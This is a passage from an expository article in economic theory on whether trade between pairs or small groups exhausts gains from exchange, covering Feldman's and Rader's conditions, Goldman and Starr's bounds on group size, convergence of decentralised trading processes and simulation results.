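The theorem depends on smooth utilities. Suppose a cook can use flour and butter only in equal amounts and has the utility function 10 × min(flour, butter) + silver. She has no ingredients. A miller has flour and a farmer has butter. Each values his own product and silver at 1 per unit and has no use for the other's product. All three have silver, but no pair can gain by trading, because neither ingredient is any use to the cook by itself. If she bought one unit of each for 2 units of silver apiece, she would gain 6 and the sellers 1 each. Flåm also shows that when utilities are kinked, each pair among three traders may agree on some price list even though no list suits all three. In Flåm's model, where people can pay any amount of money, the problem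 disappears if at least one trader has smooth preferences and can vary every holding up or down. Such a trader could sell the cook flour and butter together.

### Cutting long rings into short ones

The three silver sales illustrate a more general way to use a common good. An improving ring in which several members hold silver can be cut at each of them, so that every piece runs from one silver holder to the next. Goods pass along each piece as before, and the last person pays the first in silver, which makes the piece a ring of its own.

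Every silver holder at a cut belongs to two pieces, paying silver in one and receiving it in the other. Multiplying the products of the pieces together therefore cancels the value of silver to that person and gives the product of the original ring. Since that is above 1, at least one piece has a product above 1, and its members can gain by trading among themselves. If everyone has silver, each piece is one buyer and one seller. For Fay, Gus and Hal, the original product of 8 splits into three sales with a product of 2 each.

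This explains a theorem of Goldman and Starr that groups of up to t traders suffice if no more than t − 2 traders lack some valued good. Any ring of more than t traders then includes at least three who have the good. Cutting the ring at three of them gives pieces that each leave out at least one of the three, so the piece that improves is shorter than the original ring. We can repeat this until a ring of at most t traders remains. A t-wise optimal allocation has no such ring, so it can't have a longer one either. For example, groups of three are enough if one trader lacks the good, and groups of twelve are enough if ten do.

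Trade between pairs may not be enough if even one person lacks the good. Suppose that, in the stalled holdings, only Fay and Gus have silver, which Fay values at 1 per unit and Gus at 2. Gus would pay at most 1 unit of silver for a unit of good 2, and Fay wants at least 1, so neither can gain from a sale. Hal has no use for silver, so neither of them can buy anything from Hal with it. No pair can trade, even though the three-way exchange is still available.

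Goldman and Starr also prove that groups of t are enough for a table exactly when they are enough for the table with its rows and columns swapped, so that traders become goods and goods become traders. In a ring, each trader gives one good and receives another, and each good has one giver and one receiver. The product for the ring is the receivers' values multiplied together and divided by the givers' values. This product is the same whether the rows stand for traders or goods.

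Feldman's theorem is therefore Rader's theorem with the roles of traders and goods swapped. The same swap gives another version of the t − 2 rule, in which groups of t suffice if some trader lacks at most t − 2 goods. The proofs also correspond. In Rader's case, Una's marginal utilities serve directly as prices for the goods, while in Feldman's, the traders' marginal utilities for the common good give the weights on traders from the previous section, λᵢ = 1/vᵢ꜀.

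### Overlapping chains of holdings

Pairs can suffice even if every trader lacks some good and every good has someone who lacks it. In this example, 1 means that a trader has some of the good:

| Trader | Bread | Cheese | Wine | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leo | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mia | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kay and Leo both have bread and cheese, so at a pairwise optimal allocation they must have the same rate of substitution between the two goods. If the price of bread is 1, this shared rate gives the price of cheese. Kay's rate between wine and bread gives the price of wine, and Leo's rate between fish and bread gives the price of fish. Kay can't value fish at more than its price, or she would buy some from Leo with bread, and Leo can't value wine at more than its price for the same reason. Mia could use cheese to buy bread or wine from Kay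 and fish from Leo. Nat could use bread to buy any of the other goods from one of them. Since no such purchase benefits both sides, none of the four traders can gain by trading at these prices, so the allocation is efficient.

Rader published a general condition of this kind in 1976. Goldman and Starr restate it by adding traders to the economy one at a time and checking that each newcomer's rates of exchange between goods must match the prices already in place. Two of the newcomer's goods are linked if some earlier trader also holds both. Pairwise optimality then gives both traders the same rate between those goods. If a chain of links connects all the newcomer's goods, using only goods the newcomer holds, all the newcomer's rates between them must match the existing prices.

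The newcomer could still value a good they don't hold at more than its price. Rader ruled this out by assuming that people have no use for goods they don't hold. Goldman and Starr instead require more overlap in holdings. For every good the newcomer lacks, some earlier trader must hold both that good and one of the newcomer's goods. If the newcomer valued the missing good at more than its price, the two of them could trade. Mia and Nat meet this condition because Kay and Leo hold every other good alongside cheese and bread.

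By symmetry, one can also add goods. Two holders of a new good are linked if they have an older good in common. Chains of these links must connect all the holders, and each trader who lacks the new good must have an older good in common with some holder. Two-party trade is enough for any table that one can build by adding traders and goods in this way, starting from one trader with one good. One can build the table above by starting with Kay's bread and cheese, adding Leo with the same two goods, and then adding wine, fish, Mia and Nat in that order.

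When groups of t can trade, two goods count as linked if a chain of up to t − 1 earlier traders connects them, because these traders and the newcomer can all trade together. Only Fay holds both goods 1 and 2, but Hal has goods 1 and 3 and Gus has goods 3 and 2. This chain of two traders links goods 1 and 2 if groups of three can trade, but not if only pairs can.

### Where the known conditions leave a gap

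Goldman and Starr also found conditions that a table must meet for groups of t to suffice. One is that if the holdings of the other traders still connect all the goods when a trader is left out, that trader must pass the newcomer's test against them. Fay fails this test for pairs, since nobody else has both of her goods. So there must be some preferences for which these holdings are pairwise optimal but inefficient, such as those in the original example.

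However, everyone can pass even when two-party trade is not enough. Suppose Fay, Gus and Hal each have a twin with the same holdings and preferences. All six people now pass. For example, Fay's twin has goods 1 and 2, and Gus has goods 2 and 3. But twins have nothing to gain from trading with each other, so there is still no pair that can trade, even though the three-way exchange would help. The building procedure correctly leaves this table out, because the twins could be added to the three-trader table but that table cannot itself be built.

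So the condition that every trader must meet is too weak to guarantee efficiency, and nobody has shown that every table for which pairs suffice can be built up step by step. Goldman and Starr did not find a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, and the problem still seems to be open.

Another of their theorems makes it possible to compute whether groups of t traders suffice for any particular table. If they don't, there are preferences for which an allocation with those holdings is t-wise optimal but some t + 1 traders could gain. Goldman and Starr illustrate this with four traders in a ring. Each has one unit of a favourite good, worth 2 to them, and one unit of the next trader's favourite, worth 1 to them. The other goods are worthless to them. Only all four together can gain. But if trader 1 also valued good 4 at 2 per unit, trader 1 could give good 2 to trader 2, who gives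 good 3 to trader 3, who gives good 4 to trader 1. All three would gain, though still no pair could trade.

We therefore need to check only rings of three to find out whether pairs suffice. For each possible ring of three traders and three goods, we can use a linear programme to search for preferences that give this ring a product above 1 while every ring of two has a product of at most 1. The unknowns are the logarithms of the marginal utilities, which turn the products into sums. Pairs suffice if all these searches fail. The open problem is to describe in general the tables of holdings for which pairs suffice.

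### How much overlap to expect, and whether it lasts

Fisher notes that trade between pairs is enough, even at fixed prices, if everyone always has some of every good. Real holdings are far from this, especially when goods are finely classified. Nearly everyone may have bread, but hardly anyone has both today's bread in one town and next week's in another.

The t − 2 rule doesn't help much in a large economy. If 99% of a million people have some good, 10,000 lack it, and the rule guarantees efficiency only if groups of up to 10,002 can trade. Overlapping chains can do better. Kay and Leo connect the whole economy, though neither of them stocks everything. But a person with only one good to offer needs, for every other good, a trading partner who already holds some of both. With thousands of goods, few are likely to be held that widely, apart from one used as money. Goldman and Starr compare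 Feldman's common good to money for this reason.

All these conditions apply to what people hold when trade stops. A good that everyone had at the start doesn't help if some of them have used it up. Suppose Fay, Gus and Hal have the holdings at which their trade stalled, plus 1.5 units of silver each. A pedlar who cares only about silver offers each of them a different luxury, worth 3 to that person and nothing to the others, for 1.5 units of silver. If the three trade among themselves first, each ends up with as much silver as before and can then buy the luxury, so the result is efficient. If they go to the pedlar first, they are stalled again, because they have no silver left for each other's goods and the pedlar wants nothing else they own. Every sale benefits both sides in either order.

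A universal holder can sell all of some good in the same way. Ghosal and Porter (2010), in *Decentralized Exchange, Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics and Convergence to Efficiency*, avoid this by assuming that a bundle with some of every good is always better than one that lacks a good. This holds, for example, if utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the amounts held. Someone who has some of everything will then never sell the last of anything. If there is one such trader at the start and the others each have something to offer, that trader can supply them until everyone has some of every good. This is a strong assumption, because it means nobody who has some of every good would give up all of any one good, however high its price.

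Deride, Jofré and Rockafellar (2023), in *Reaching an equilibrium of prices and holdings of goods through direct buying and selling*, need much less. In their model, everybody must always keep some money. People may have other essential goods too, but they don't have to. If Fay's utility from s units of silver were ln s instead of s, for instance, its marginal utility would rise without limit as she ran out, so she would stop buying the pedlar's luxury before her silver was gone. If the same were true of Gus and Hal, all three would still have silver when trade between pairs stopped, and Feldman's theorem would apply.

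## How many traders an improving trade needs and what they must know

When holdings overlap too little for pairs to exhaust the gains from trade, a larger group has to trade together, but it never needs more members than there are goods. In an economy with three goods and a million people, every inefficient allocation leaves some group of two or three who could make a Pareto-improving trade among themselves. Goldman and Starr credit this bound to Madden's *Efficient Sequences of Non-Monetary Exchange* (1975) and to *Trader-Commodity Parity Theorems* (1976) by Graham, Jennergren and colleagues.

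### Cutting a ring at a repeated good

By the cycle test, an inefficient allocation contains an improving ring, or else someone holds a good that is useless to them but that another person wants, which the two can fix between themselves. A ring in which no good appears twice has as many members as goods, so it can't have more members than the economy has goods. To prove the bound, we only need to show how to remove repeated goods.

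Suppose Pam gives eggs to Roy, Roy gives milk to Sue, Sue gives eggs to Tom, and Tom gives honey to Pam. This ring has four people but only three goods, because eggs change hands twice. Honey is worth twice as much as eggs to Pam, eggs are worth twice as much as milk to Roy, milk is worth 0.8 times as much as eggs to Sue, and eggs are worth half as much as honey to Tom. The product of these ratios is 2 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6, which is more than 1, so all four can gain.

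If Pam's eggs go to Tom and Sue's eggs go to Roy instead, the ring splits into two pairs. Everyone still gives and receives the same kinds of goods, so the four ratios stay the same. Pam and Tom's ratios multiply to 2 × 0.5 = 1, so they can't gain. Roy and Sue's multiply to 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so they can gain without the others.

We can cut any ring in this way wherever a good repeats. As with the cuts at silver holders, at least one piece must have a product above 1. A piece consisting of one person giving and receiving the same good has a product of 1, so we discard it. By the same reasoning, we can cut a ring at any person who appears twice. Repeated cutting leads to a simple ring, in which no trader and no good appears more than once. *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores* (2019) states the efficiency test in terms of simple rings, for a problem in which people divide burdens instead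 of goods.

Goldman and Starr's own proof uses Ostroy and Starr's method of splitting a balanced trade into rings. Those rings are also simple, so none has more members than the number of traders or the number of goods, whichever is smaller. Some rings in such a split may hurt their members, but starting from a ring that already improves avoids this problem.

The bound also holds for kinked preferences, like those of the cook who needs flour and butter together, as long as efficient groups have supporting prices. The price lists that suit a given trader form a convex set. With m goods, these sets lie in a space of m − 1 dimensions, because only relative prices matter. By Helly's theorem, if every m of these sets have a point in common, then all of them do. So if every group of m traders has prices that suit all its members, one price list suits everybody.

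### A ring in which everyone is needed

No smaller bound works for every economy. In a circle of n traders, trader i holds one unit of good i, worth 2 to that trader, and one unit of good i + 1, worth 1. Trader n holds goods n and 1. Each trader values no other goods. With n = 3, the traders are Fay, Gus and Hal. For any n, everyone gains if each trader passes the good worth 1 to the next trader, who values it at 2.

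Suppose trader n stays away. Let good n cost 1, good n − 1 cost 2, good n − 2 cost 4, and so on up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ for good 1. Each remaining trader already holds their favourite good, which costs twice as much as their second-best and is worth twice as much to them, so none wants to trade at these prices. The prices therefore support the holdings of traders 1 to n − 1, and no group of these traders can gain by trading among themselves. The circle is symmetric, so the same is true whichever trader stays away.

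With ten traders, good 1 costs 512 times as much as good 10 at these prices. Trader 10 holds both and values good 10 more, so he would want to sell good 1. This rules the prices out, even though no other trader objects to them.

Debreu's coefficient is 3/4 for every n, so a longer circle wastes just as large a share of resources when trade stalls. In a circle of 1,000 people, a quarter of everything would still go to waste even if every group of up to 999 could meet and trade. But the example needs 1,000 different goods and holdings that barely overlap.

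### Why some preferences always make one more trader enough

In the circle of ten, groups of three to nine achieve no more than pairs do, but with other preferences the same holdings would let three traders gain where no pair can. This follows from the theorem behind the test for tables of holdings, which says that where groups of t don't suffice, there are preferences for which t + 1 traders can improve some t-wise optimal allocation. So if a pattern of holdings lets groups of four improve on what pairs can do for some preferences, it also lets groups of three do so for some preferences.

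We can restate Goldman and Starr's proof in terms of rings. From all the preferences for which the allocation is t-wise optimal but inefficient, we choose those that give the shortest improving ring. Suppose this ring had at least t + 2 members. Somewhere in it, Val gives corn to Wyn, and Wyn gives rice to Zoe.

1. Change Zoe's preferences so that a unit of corn is worth as much to her as the most rice that Wyn would give for it. This must raise the value of corn to her, since otherwise Val could already have given it directly to Zoe, and the ring would not have been the shortest.
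2. Val can now give the corn directly to Zoe. Without Wyn, the ring has the same product and one member fewer.
3. This ring is shorter than any improving ring that is possible when the allocation is t-wise optimal. Under the changed preferences, then, the allocation is not t-wise optimal, and some ring of at most t traders improves.
4. In that ring Zoe must receive corn, because a higher value of corn to her helps no other ring. Let Wyn take the corn instead and give Zoe rice. The ring now works with Zoe's original preferences, and it has at most t + 1 members.

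But the shortest ring under the original preferences had at least t + 2 members, which is a contradiction. So it has t + 1 members.

The theorem doesn't specify how large a group is needed for any particular preferences. People who have no improving trades left in pairs can't conclude that adding a third person would be enough, as the circle of ten shows.

### Trade at given prices

So far the members of a ring could choose their own rates of exchange. In the priced versions of the Edgeworth process, each person's purchases must equal their sales in value. The process assumes that trade takes place whenever some group can gain, which is a strong assumption if the group has to be large. Madden (1978) defended it in *Why the Edgeworth Process Assumption Isn't That Bad*. In 1989 Fisher described the same bound on group size as already known, along with the result that pairs are enough if everyone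 always holds some of every good.

The bound on group size follows from counting dimensions. A person's trade is a list of m changes in holdings, one for each good. Since the trade must balance in value, any m − 1 of the changes determine the last. Suppose a large group can make a Pareto improvement in which Abe gains. The other members' changes add up to the opposite of Abe's. By Carathéodory's theorem, we can produce the opposite of Abe's changes by scaling the trades of at most m − 1 of the others up or down and dropping the rest. If necessary, we shrink all the trades by the same factor until none is larger than in the original plan. With concave utilities, someone who doesn't lose from a trade doesn't lose from a fraction of it, and Abe still gains.

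The second result is less obvious, because two people may most want to buy the same good and sell the same good, yet still gain from trading with each other. Suppose cider, jam and soap each cost 1, and their marginal utilities are 6, 2 and 1 for Abe and 4, 3 and 1 for Bea. Both would most like to buy cider and sell soap. But if Abe gives Bea 2 units of jam for a unit of cider and a unit of soap, he gains 6 + 1 − 4 = 3 and she gains 6 − 4 − 1 = 1.

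If two people each hold some of every good, they run out of trades like this only when they have the same preferences over small balanced trades. So if everyone holds some of every good and no pair can gain by trading, they all share those preferences. Any change one person wants, the others would also want for themselves. Since the changes in a trade add up to zero, they can't all get what they want.

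Rader's condition, that one person holds some of every good, is enough at any given moment. That person, Una, could take the other side of any small trade. If no pair that includes her can gain, then any balanced change in holdings that benefits somebody would also benefit Una if she made it, and any change that leaves somebody indifferent would not hurt her. In a Pareto improvement, each person's change would have to be one of these two kinds. But the changes add up to zero, which is worth nothing to Una, so none of them can benefit anyone.

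Feldman's condition, that everyone holds the same valued good, is not enough once prices are fixed. Fay, Gus and Hal again have 1.5 units of silver each, but each of the other three goods now has a fixed price of half a unit. Everyone wants to buy a favourite good at that price, but no pair can trade because nobody will sell even a second-best good, which is worth a whole unit to its owner. The three-way exchange still benefits everyone, and it satisfies the rule about values because the three goods have the same price.

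At a price of 3 units of silver, by contrast, pairs can trade if the buyer pays partly in good 3. Gus won't pay 3 units of silver for a unit of good 2, which is worth only 2 to him. But he could offer Fay 1.2 units of silver and 0.6 units of good 3, which together are worth 3 at the fixed prices. Good 3 is worthless to Fay, so she is in effect giving him a discount. She gets 1.2 units of silver for something worth 1 to her, and he gives up goods worth 1.8 to him for something worth 2.

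To find this trade, or Abe and Bea's, someone would have to know how much each person values one good relative to another. A list of who wants to buy and sell what would not be enough. Fisher extends the results on group size but shows that, when some people lack some goods, forming the right coalition can require very detailed information about preferences. His objection therefore applies even when the group would be small.

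### Searching through groups or searching for a ring

One way to find an improving trade is to let every possible group meet. From n traders, one can form n!/(t!(n − t)!) groups of size t, or roughly nᵗ/t! when n is much larger than t.

| Traders | Pairs | Groups of 3 | Groups of 5 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 | 184,756 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75,287,520 | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
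| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | 8.3 × 10¹² | 2.6 × 10²³ |

Many groups can meet at once, but each person can attend only one meeting at a time. Among 1,000 people, each person belongs to 999 pairs, 498,501 groups of three and about 166 million groups of four. If a meeting takes one minute, all the pairs can meet in about 17 hours. The groups of three need at least 346 days, and the groups of four need at least 315 years. A group that found nothing to trade may have to meet again if its members' holdings have changed since.

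Someone who knows all the marginal utilities can look for a ring directly, without the meetings. By Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi's formula, the work for n traders and m goods grows at most in proportion to nm(n + m), which is about 10 million for 1,000 traders and 10 goods. Checking every group of ten traders at a billion groups per second would take more than eight million years. The direct search is fast because it builds chains of exchanges one link at a time instead of listing every group. Its speed also depends on the goods being divisible. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi note that if each item must go whole to one person, deciding whether an allocation is efficient is co-NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

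For 1,000 traders and 10 goods, the direct search needs 10,000 marginal utilities. That is little data, but it is spread over 1,000 people, and much of it changes with every trade. Each member of a proposed ring only has to decide whether what they would receive is worth more to them than what they would give. Proposing the ring is much harder, because the proposer has to know about people they may never deal with. Fay has no reason to think Gus's good 3 is useful unless she knows that Hal wants it and has good 1 to offer.

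Ostroy and Starr illustrate the problem with a scholar who pays a 15-dollar hotel bill with a copy of his own textbook. The hotel keeper gives it to a soap distributor, who passes it to a detergent manufacturer. The manufacturer gives it to a stockholder, whose son at university passes it to a student who needs it for a course. The hotel keeper is unlikely to accept the book unless he knows that the distributor's supplier will take it.

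They also show that a lack of information can be the obstacle even when pairs can carry out every trade. In their model, equilibrium prices are already known, and so is what each person should end up buying and selling. Every pair meets exactly once, in an arbitrary order. At each meeting, the two must exchange goods of equal value and can hand over only what they have. They may accept goods they don't want, which pairs in a pairwise optimal allocation would refuse.

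If a coordinator knows everybody's outstanding purchases and sales, some rule for the meetings always completes all the planned trades. Under the rule that Ostroy and Starr construct, a pair must sometimes pass up a trade that would benefit both, or swap goods that neither wants, because of what other people will need later. But if each pair knows only who the two of them are, what they still want to buy and sell, and what they have traded so far, no rule works in every case. Ostroy and Starr prove this with economies of five traders and four goods that look identical to the two people meeting but require them to make different trades. This limited information is enough if people can keep meeting for as many rounds as there are traders.

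## Running the process: what repeated trade converges to

Traders who can keep meeting don't have to find the right trades immediately. Suppose groups of up to t traders meet repeatedly, all deals are final, and a group trades only if every member gains. If all the groups keep getting good enough chances to trade, the holdings approach a t-wise optimal allocation. By the bound on group size, this allocation is efficient if t is at least the number of goods. When only pairs trade, it is efficient if the final holdings overlap enough.

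### The convergence argument

Ghosal and Porter prove convergence for pairs, and the same argument works for larger groups. It assumes that utilities are continuous and that everyone prefers more of every good.

1. Nobody's utility ever falls, and nobody can do better than own everything in the economy. So each trader's utility rises towards some limit.
2. The holdings may keep changing, but the stock of each good is fixed, so they must return again and again to the neighbourhood of some allocation. Call it L. By continuity, each trader's utility at L equals the limit in step 1.
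3. Suppose some group of up to t traders could make a Pareto improvement at L. They could then share it so that each of them gains at least some amount g. By continuity, each could still gain at least g/2 whenever the holdings are close enough to L.
4. Suppose also that, each time the holdings are that close, the group has at least some fixed probability of meeting and making a trade from which each member gains at least g/4. With probability one, it will do so infinitely often, and its members' utilities will rise without limit. That contradicts step 1, so no group of up to t traders can improve on L.

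Step 4 can fail if the trades shrink too quickly. Suppose a farmer has 3 sacks of barley, worth 1 each to him and 2 each to a brewer with plenty of silver. At a price of 1.5, they trade one sack, then half a sack, then a quarter, and so on. Both gain from every trade, but even if they trade forever, the farmer sells only 2 sacks in total. If they instead traded 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, he would sell the last of his barley at the eleventh trade, because the sum of these fractions grows without limit. Flåm's model therefore requires the sizes of a pair's trades to have an infinite sum as long as the pair's possible gains stay above some level.

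The argument shows that utilities converge, but not that holdings do. Holdings also converge if L is efficient and everyone strictly prefers the average of two equally good bundles to either one. If holdings kept returning to a second allocation as well, it would give everyone the same utilities as L, and the average of the two would be a Pareto improvement on both, which is impossible when L is efficient. This reasoning doesn't apply if L is only pairwise optimal, because moving to the average might require a trade among more than two people.

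When trade is between pairs, whether L is efficient depends on who holds what at L. Someone who spends half of their remaining silver in every round has some after every round but none in the limit, so Feldman's theorem, which requires a good that everyone holds, would not apply.

### How early trades restrict later ones

Suppose Liv has 3 apples and 1 nut, and Max has 1 apple and 3 nuts. Each person's utility is the number of apples times the number of nuts, so both start with a utility of 3. An allocation is efficient if each person has as many apples as nuts. Liv could end up with anything from 1.73 to 2.27 of each good, because outside that range either Liv or Max would be worse off than at the start.

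If Liv first trades 1 apple for 0.8 nuts, her utility rises to 3.6 and Max's to 4.4. She can then end up only with between 1.897 and 1.902 of each good. If she instead trades 0.8 apples for 1 nut, her utility rises to 4.4 and Max's to 3.6, and she will end up with between 2.098 and 2.103 of each good. After either trade, they can no longer reach the Walrasian equilibrium, in which both have 2 of each good, because the one with utility 4.4 would have to accept a loss.

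Uzawa notes that the end point of Walras's procedure, unlike that of barter, depends only on the initial holdings. Barter also redistributes wealth. In the example, apples and nuts have the same supporting price at every efficient allocation. At that price, Liv starts with goods worth 4 and ends the first path with goods worth 3.8, so she loses wealth to Max even though her utility rises.

The outcome can vary in more ways when there are more traders. Deride and colleagues count equations and unknowns for an economy in which everyone always keeps some of every good, and they expect the possible end points for m traders to form a surface of m − 1 dimensions. For Liv and Max, this is a line. In their simulations, runs that started from the same holdings reached different equilibria, depending on which traders happened to meet and which good they considered. When holdings overlap less, the order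 of meetings can also determine whether the outcome is efficient, as it did when Fay, Gus and Hal met the pedlar.

### Uzawa, Hahn and trade at moving prices

In the early 1960s Hirofumi Uzawa and Frank Hahn proved convergence for versions of the Edgeworth process with market prices. In an example of Uzawa's that Negishi describes, holdings move steadily towards the reallocation that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, where the weights represent bargaining power. The maximisation considers only reallocations in which nobody becomes worse off and nobody receives goods worth more at current prices than those they give up. Meanwhile, the price of each good rises if people want more of it than there is and falls if they want less.

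Prices can also stop trade. In the apple economy, an apple is worth 1 nut to Ann and 5 to Bob. If the price is 6 nuts, Ann wants to sell but Bob won't buy, and they can't trade until the price falls below 5. Hahn therefore had to show that prices move so that trade can start again. When nobody can trade at the current prices, some good (here, nuts) gives everyone the most utility per unit of money. Hahn assumed that total demand for this good then exceeds the supply, so its price rises. The assumption holds if each person's utility is the sum of separate utilities from each good. It can fail if some goods are strong substitutes, and Negishi points out that the price may then fall even though everybody wants more of the good.

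Both versions rule out the stall by assumption, because the Edgeworth process applies its rule to groups of any size. Fay, Gus and Hal would make their three-way exchange as soon as prices allowed it, and a circle of 1,000 people would do the same with theirs. Fisher (1975), in *The Stability of General Equilibrium*, objected that this requires a great deal of information and ignores the costs of forming coalitions. He knew of the bound on group size from an unpublished result by David Schmeidler, but thought it was little help, especially if the same good at different dates counts as several goods.

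Fisher also doubted that the process could include consumption and production along the way. People who eat or invest before trade has finished sometimes regret it and end up with lower utility than they expected, which is hard to fit into a proof that relies on utilities never falling.

He preferred the Hahn–Negishi process, in which markets are organised well enough that no good ever has both unsatisfied buyers and unsatisfied sellers. Goods that people still want to buy rise in price and goods they still want to sell fall in price, so the utility they hope to reach falls until their plans are compatible. In the Edgeworth process, by contrast, the utility they actually have rises.

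A recent extension, *Stochastic Non-Tâtonnement Processes and the Attraction Principle* (2025), lets chance affect both the prices and the speed of trade. It proves that the holdings approach efficiency with probability one if trade is fast enough. The theorem covers only two traders and two goods, so the one pair is the whole economy and no stall can arise.

### Complete bargains and random bids

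Feldman's 1973 process has no market prices. Pairs take turns, and each pair trades until it reaches its own core, where both people are at least as well off as before and have no gains left to share. This prevents pairs from making trades that are too small to use up the available gains. However, the two people have to find an optimal division of everything they own. Flåm thinks this is too much to expect, because real people are rarely expert negotiators and an exact solution requires them to reveal their preferences fully.

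Feldman's process can still stall, since Fay, Gus and Hal could take turns forever without trading. The limit is always pairwise optimal, but to show that it is also efficient, Feldman had to assume that there is a good everyone holds and values.

A process with a referee can continue where trade between pairs stalls. In the process described by Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter (1975) in *A Stochastic Decentralized Resource Allocation Process*, all the traders bid at the same time in each round. Every trader picks at random a trade that would be at least as good for them as the latest agreement, and bids for a small range of acceptable trades around it. If some combination of trades from these bids balances, so that what some people give equals what others receive, it becomes the new agreement. If several combinations balance, one is chosen at random. If none does, the old agreement stands.

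Their main theorem is that, with probability one, the traders' utilities approach those of an efficient allocation. The key step is to show that, whatever the current agreement is, the next one has at least a fixed probability γ > 0 of being close to efficient. The proof doesn't need convex preferences, and a version of the theorem covers indivisible goods, so the process can succeed where competitive markets fail. If we give the worthless goods in the stalled example a small positive value, the theorem applies to Fay, Gus and Hal, who would eventually happen to bid for compatible parts of the three-way exchange.

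This process assumes that somebody can compare everyone's bids, though not that the right group forms, and it may take a very large number of rounds. Suppose each trader independently has a one in ten chance of bidding for their own part of a particular exchange in any round. Three traders would all do so in the same round about once in 1,000 rounds, and ten traders about once in 10 billion.

The theorem can fail if the bids needed to reach an efficient outcome have zero probability. Hurwicz and colleagues construct a case with two goods in which one trader has a unit of the first good and the other has nothing. The outcome is efficient only if half a unit changes hands. The owner's acceptable bids for this trade all lie on a line, because nobody has any of the second good. But the owner picks bids at random from a two-dimensional area, so the probability of picking one on that line is zero.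 The example is artificial, since the owner has to gain from giving the good away. The problem doesn't arise in a pure exchange economy with continuous preferences in which more is always better.

### Random offers between pairs

In each period of Ghosal and Porter's model, two traders meet, with every pair equally likely, and one makes an offer. The proposer picks it at random from all the exchanges that would make the proposer better off and leave both traders with some of every good. The other trader accepts if the exchange makes them better off too. The traders don't need a referee or the ability to work out an optimal bargain. A proposer needs to know only their own preferences and what the two of them own, and neither trader thinks about future meetings.

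The offers must satisfy a condition that corresponds to step 4. For any set of possible offers, the chance of an offer from that set must be at least some fixed positive fraction of what it would be if all offers were equally likely. Ghosal and Porter show that without this condition, two people who could both gain from trade may never trade. In their example, the chance that the proposer makes an acceptable offer in period t is the usual chance multiplied by 1/2ᵗ⁺¹. If the usual chance is 0.4, the chance that anyone ever makes an acceptable offer is less than 0.4 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …) = 0.2. The two therefore have a more than 80% chance of never trading, however long they keep meeting.

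The process can still converge if good offers become rarer, as long as this happens slowly enough. If the multiplier were 1/(t + 1), the chances would add up to infinity, and the two people would eventually trade with probability one. Ghosal and Porter also note that their condition needs to hold only in some fixed share of the periods. Traders can behave in any way for a finite time, for instance by speculating on future prices, and the process will still converge if they follow the rules afterwards.

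Under these conditions the limit is pairwise optimal with probability one. To show that it is also efficient, Ghosal and Porter assume that utilities are smooth and that traders never give up the last of any good. These assumptions rule out the stall. They acknowledge that without such assumptions, traders may make no trades in an economy that needs exchanges among three traders, and they study whether occasional trades that leave someone worse off can help.

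### How fast holdings converge

Ghosal and Porter measured the speed of their process in computer simulations. Each trader's utility was a weighted sum of the logarithms of the amounts held, with random weights and random initial holdings. Every trader made one offer per round. After a faster start, the gap between total utility and its final level shrank by a roughly constant percentage per round. Their estimated rates imply these times for the gap to halve:

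| Traders | Goods | Rounds for the gap to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 265 |
| 50 | 5 | 365 |
| 50 | 6 | 330 |
| 50 | 7 | 330 |
| 25 | 5 | 300 |
| 50 | 5 | 315 |
| 75 | 5 | 315 |
| 100 | 5 | 300 |

The number of rounds needed to halve the gap does not clearly depend on the number of traders or goods. Two sets of simulations both included an economy with 50 traders and 5 goods, and their estimates for it differ by 50 rounds, which is more than most of the differences between economies of different sizes. But a round contains more offers when there are more traders, so halving the gap takes about 7,500 offers with 25 traders and about 30,000 with 100.

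The simulations also tested the effect of restricting who could trade with whom. Ghosal and Porter compared 50 traders who could all meet with 50 arranged in a ring, who could trade only with their four nearest neighbours. They also tried a random network in which traders had four partners on average. The average path was almost the same in all three cases. Convergence was slower in a star network, where everyone has to trade with one person in the middle. In the star network, a trader's final wealth had little to do with their initial wealth, while in the unrestricted economy the two were clearly related, though with a lot of random variation.

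A network doesn't change the final result in these economies as long as it connects everybody, directly or through others. When everyone holds some of every good, two partners who have finished trading have the same marginal rates of substitution. Their other partners share those rates too, so the rates are the same across the whole network.

All the simulated traders started with some of every good and had logarithmic utilities, so trade between pairs was bound to be enough to achieve all the gains from trade. The results show how fast pairs can do this, at least with up to 100 traders and seven goods, but they don't cover economies where trade between pairs can stall while gains remain.

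### Whether trade is easier than computing prices

*The Complexity of Exchange* (Axtell 2005) argues that decentralised trade is more plausible than Walras's auctioneer because it needs much less computation. The known methods for calculating equilibrium prices centrally can take time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the economy. In Axtell's alternative, many temporary coalitions trade at the same time. When the coalitions are pairs, the number of interactions required grows only in proportion to the number of traders times the square of the number of goods. With the same number of traders, ten times as many goods would require 100 times as many interactions.

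This comparison is somewhat unfair to the auctioneer, who has to find an equilibrium for the endowments people start with, whereas the temporary coalitions can end up at any of a large set of efficient allocations. As Axtell notes, people may pay different prices for the same good, wealth changes hands and the result is not in the core. A central planner who could accept any of these allocations would also have an easy task. With linear utilities, for example, the linear programme for testing efficiency finds an efficient allocation that leaves nobody worse off than at the start.

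Ghosal and Porter add that Axtell makes a strong assumption by having each coalition's members go straight to an outcome that is efficient for them. He also doesn't explain how the members find one another. Trade can stall if coalitions are limited to pairs and holdings don't overlap enough, but allowing larger coalitions again raises the question of who brings their members together.

### Buying and selling for money

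Traders don't need to reach optimal bargains if they have money. In Flåm's model, everyone measures utility in money and can pay any amount. When two people meet, they look for a mix of goods, called a direction of trade, that would raise their combined utility if one passed it to the other. They don't have to find the best direction, as long as their gain per unit traded is always at least some fixed fraction, say a tenth, of the highest rate available to them. The one who gains from the transfer then pays the other.

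Flåm proves that no pair can gain from further trade at any limit of the process, provided that every pair meets at least once in each period of some fixed length and that trades shrink towards zero, but not too quickly. He makes no claim about speed. If at least one trader is of the kind who could sell the cook flour and butter together, the limit is also a market equilibrium. Trade cannot stall as it did for Fay, Gus and Hal, because the model assumes that nobody can run out of money.

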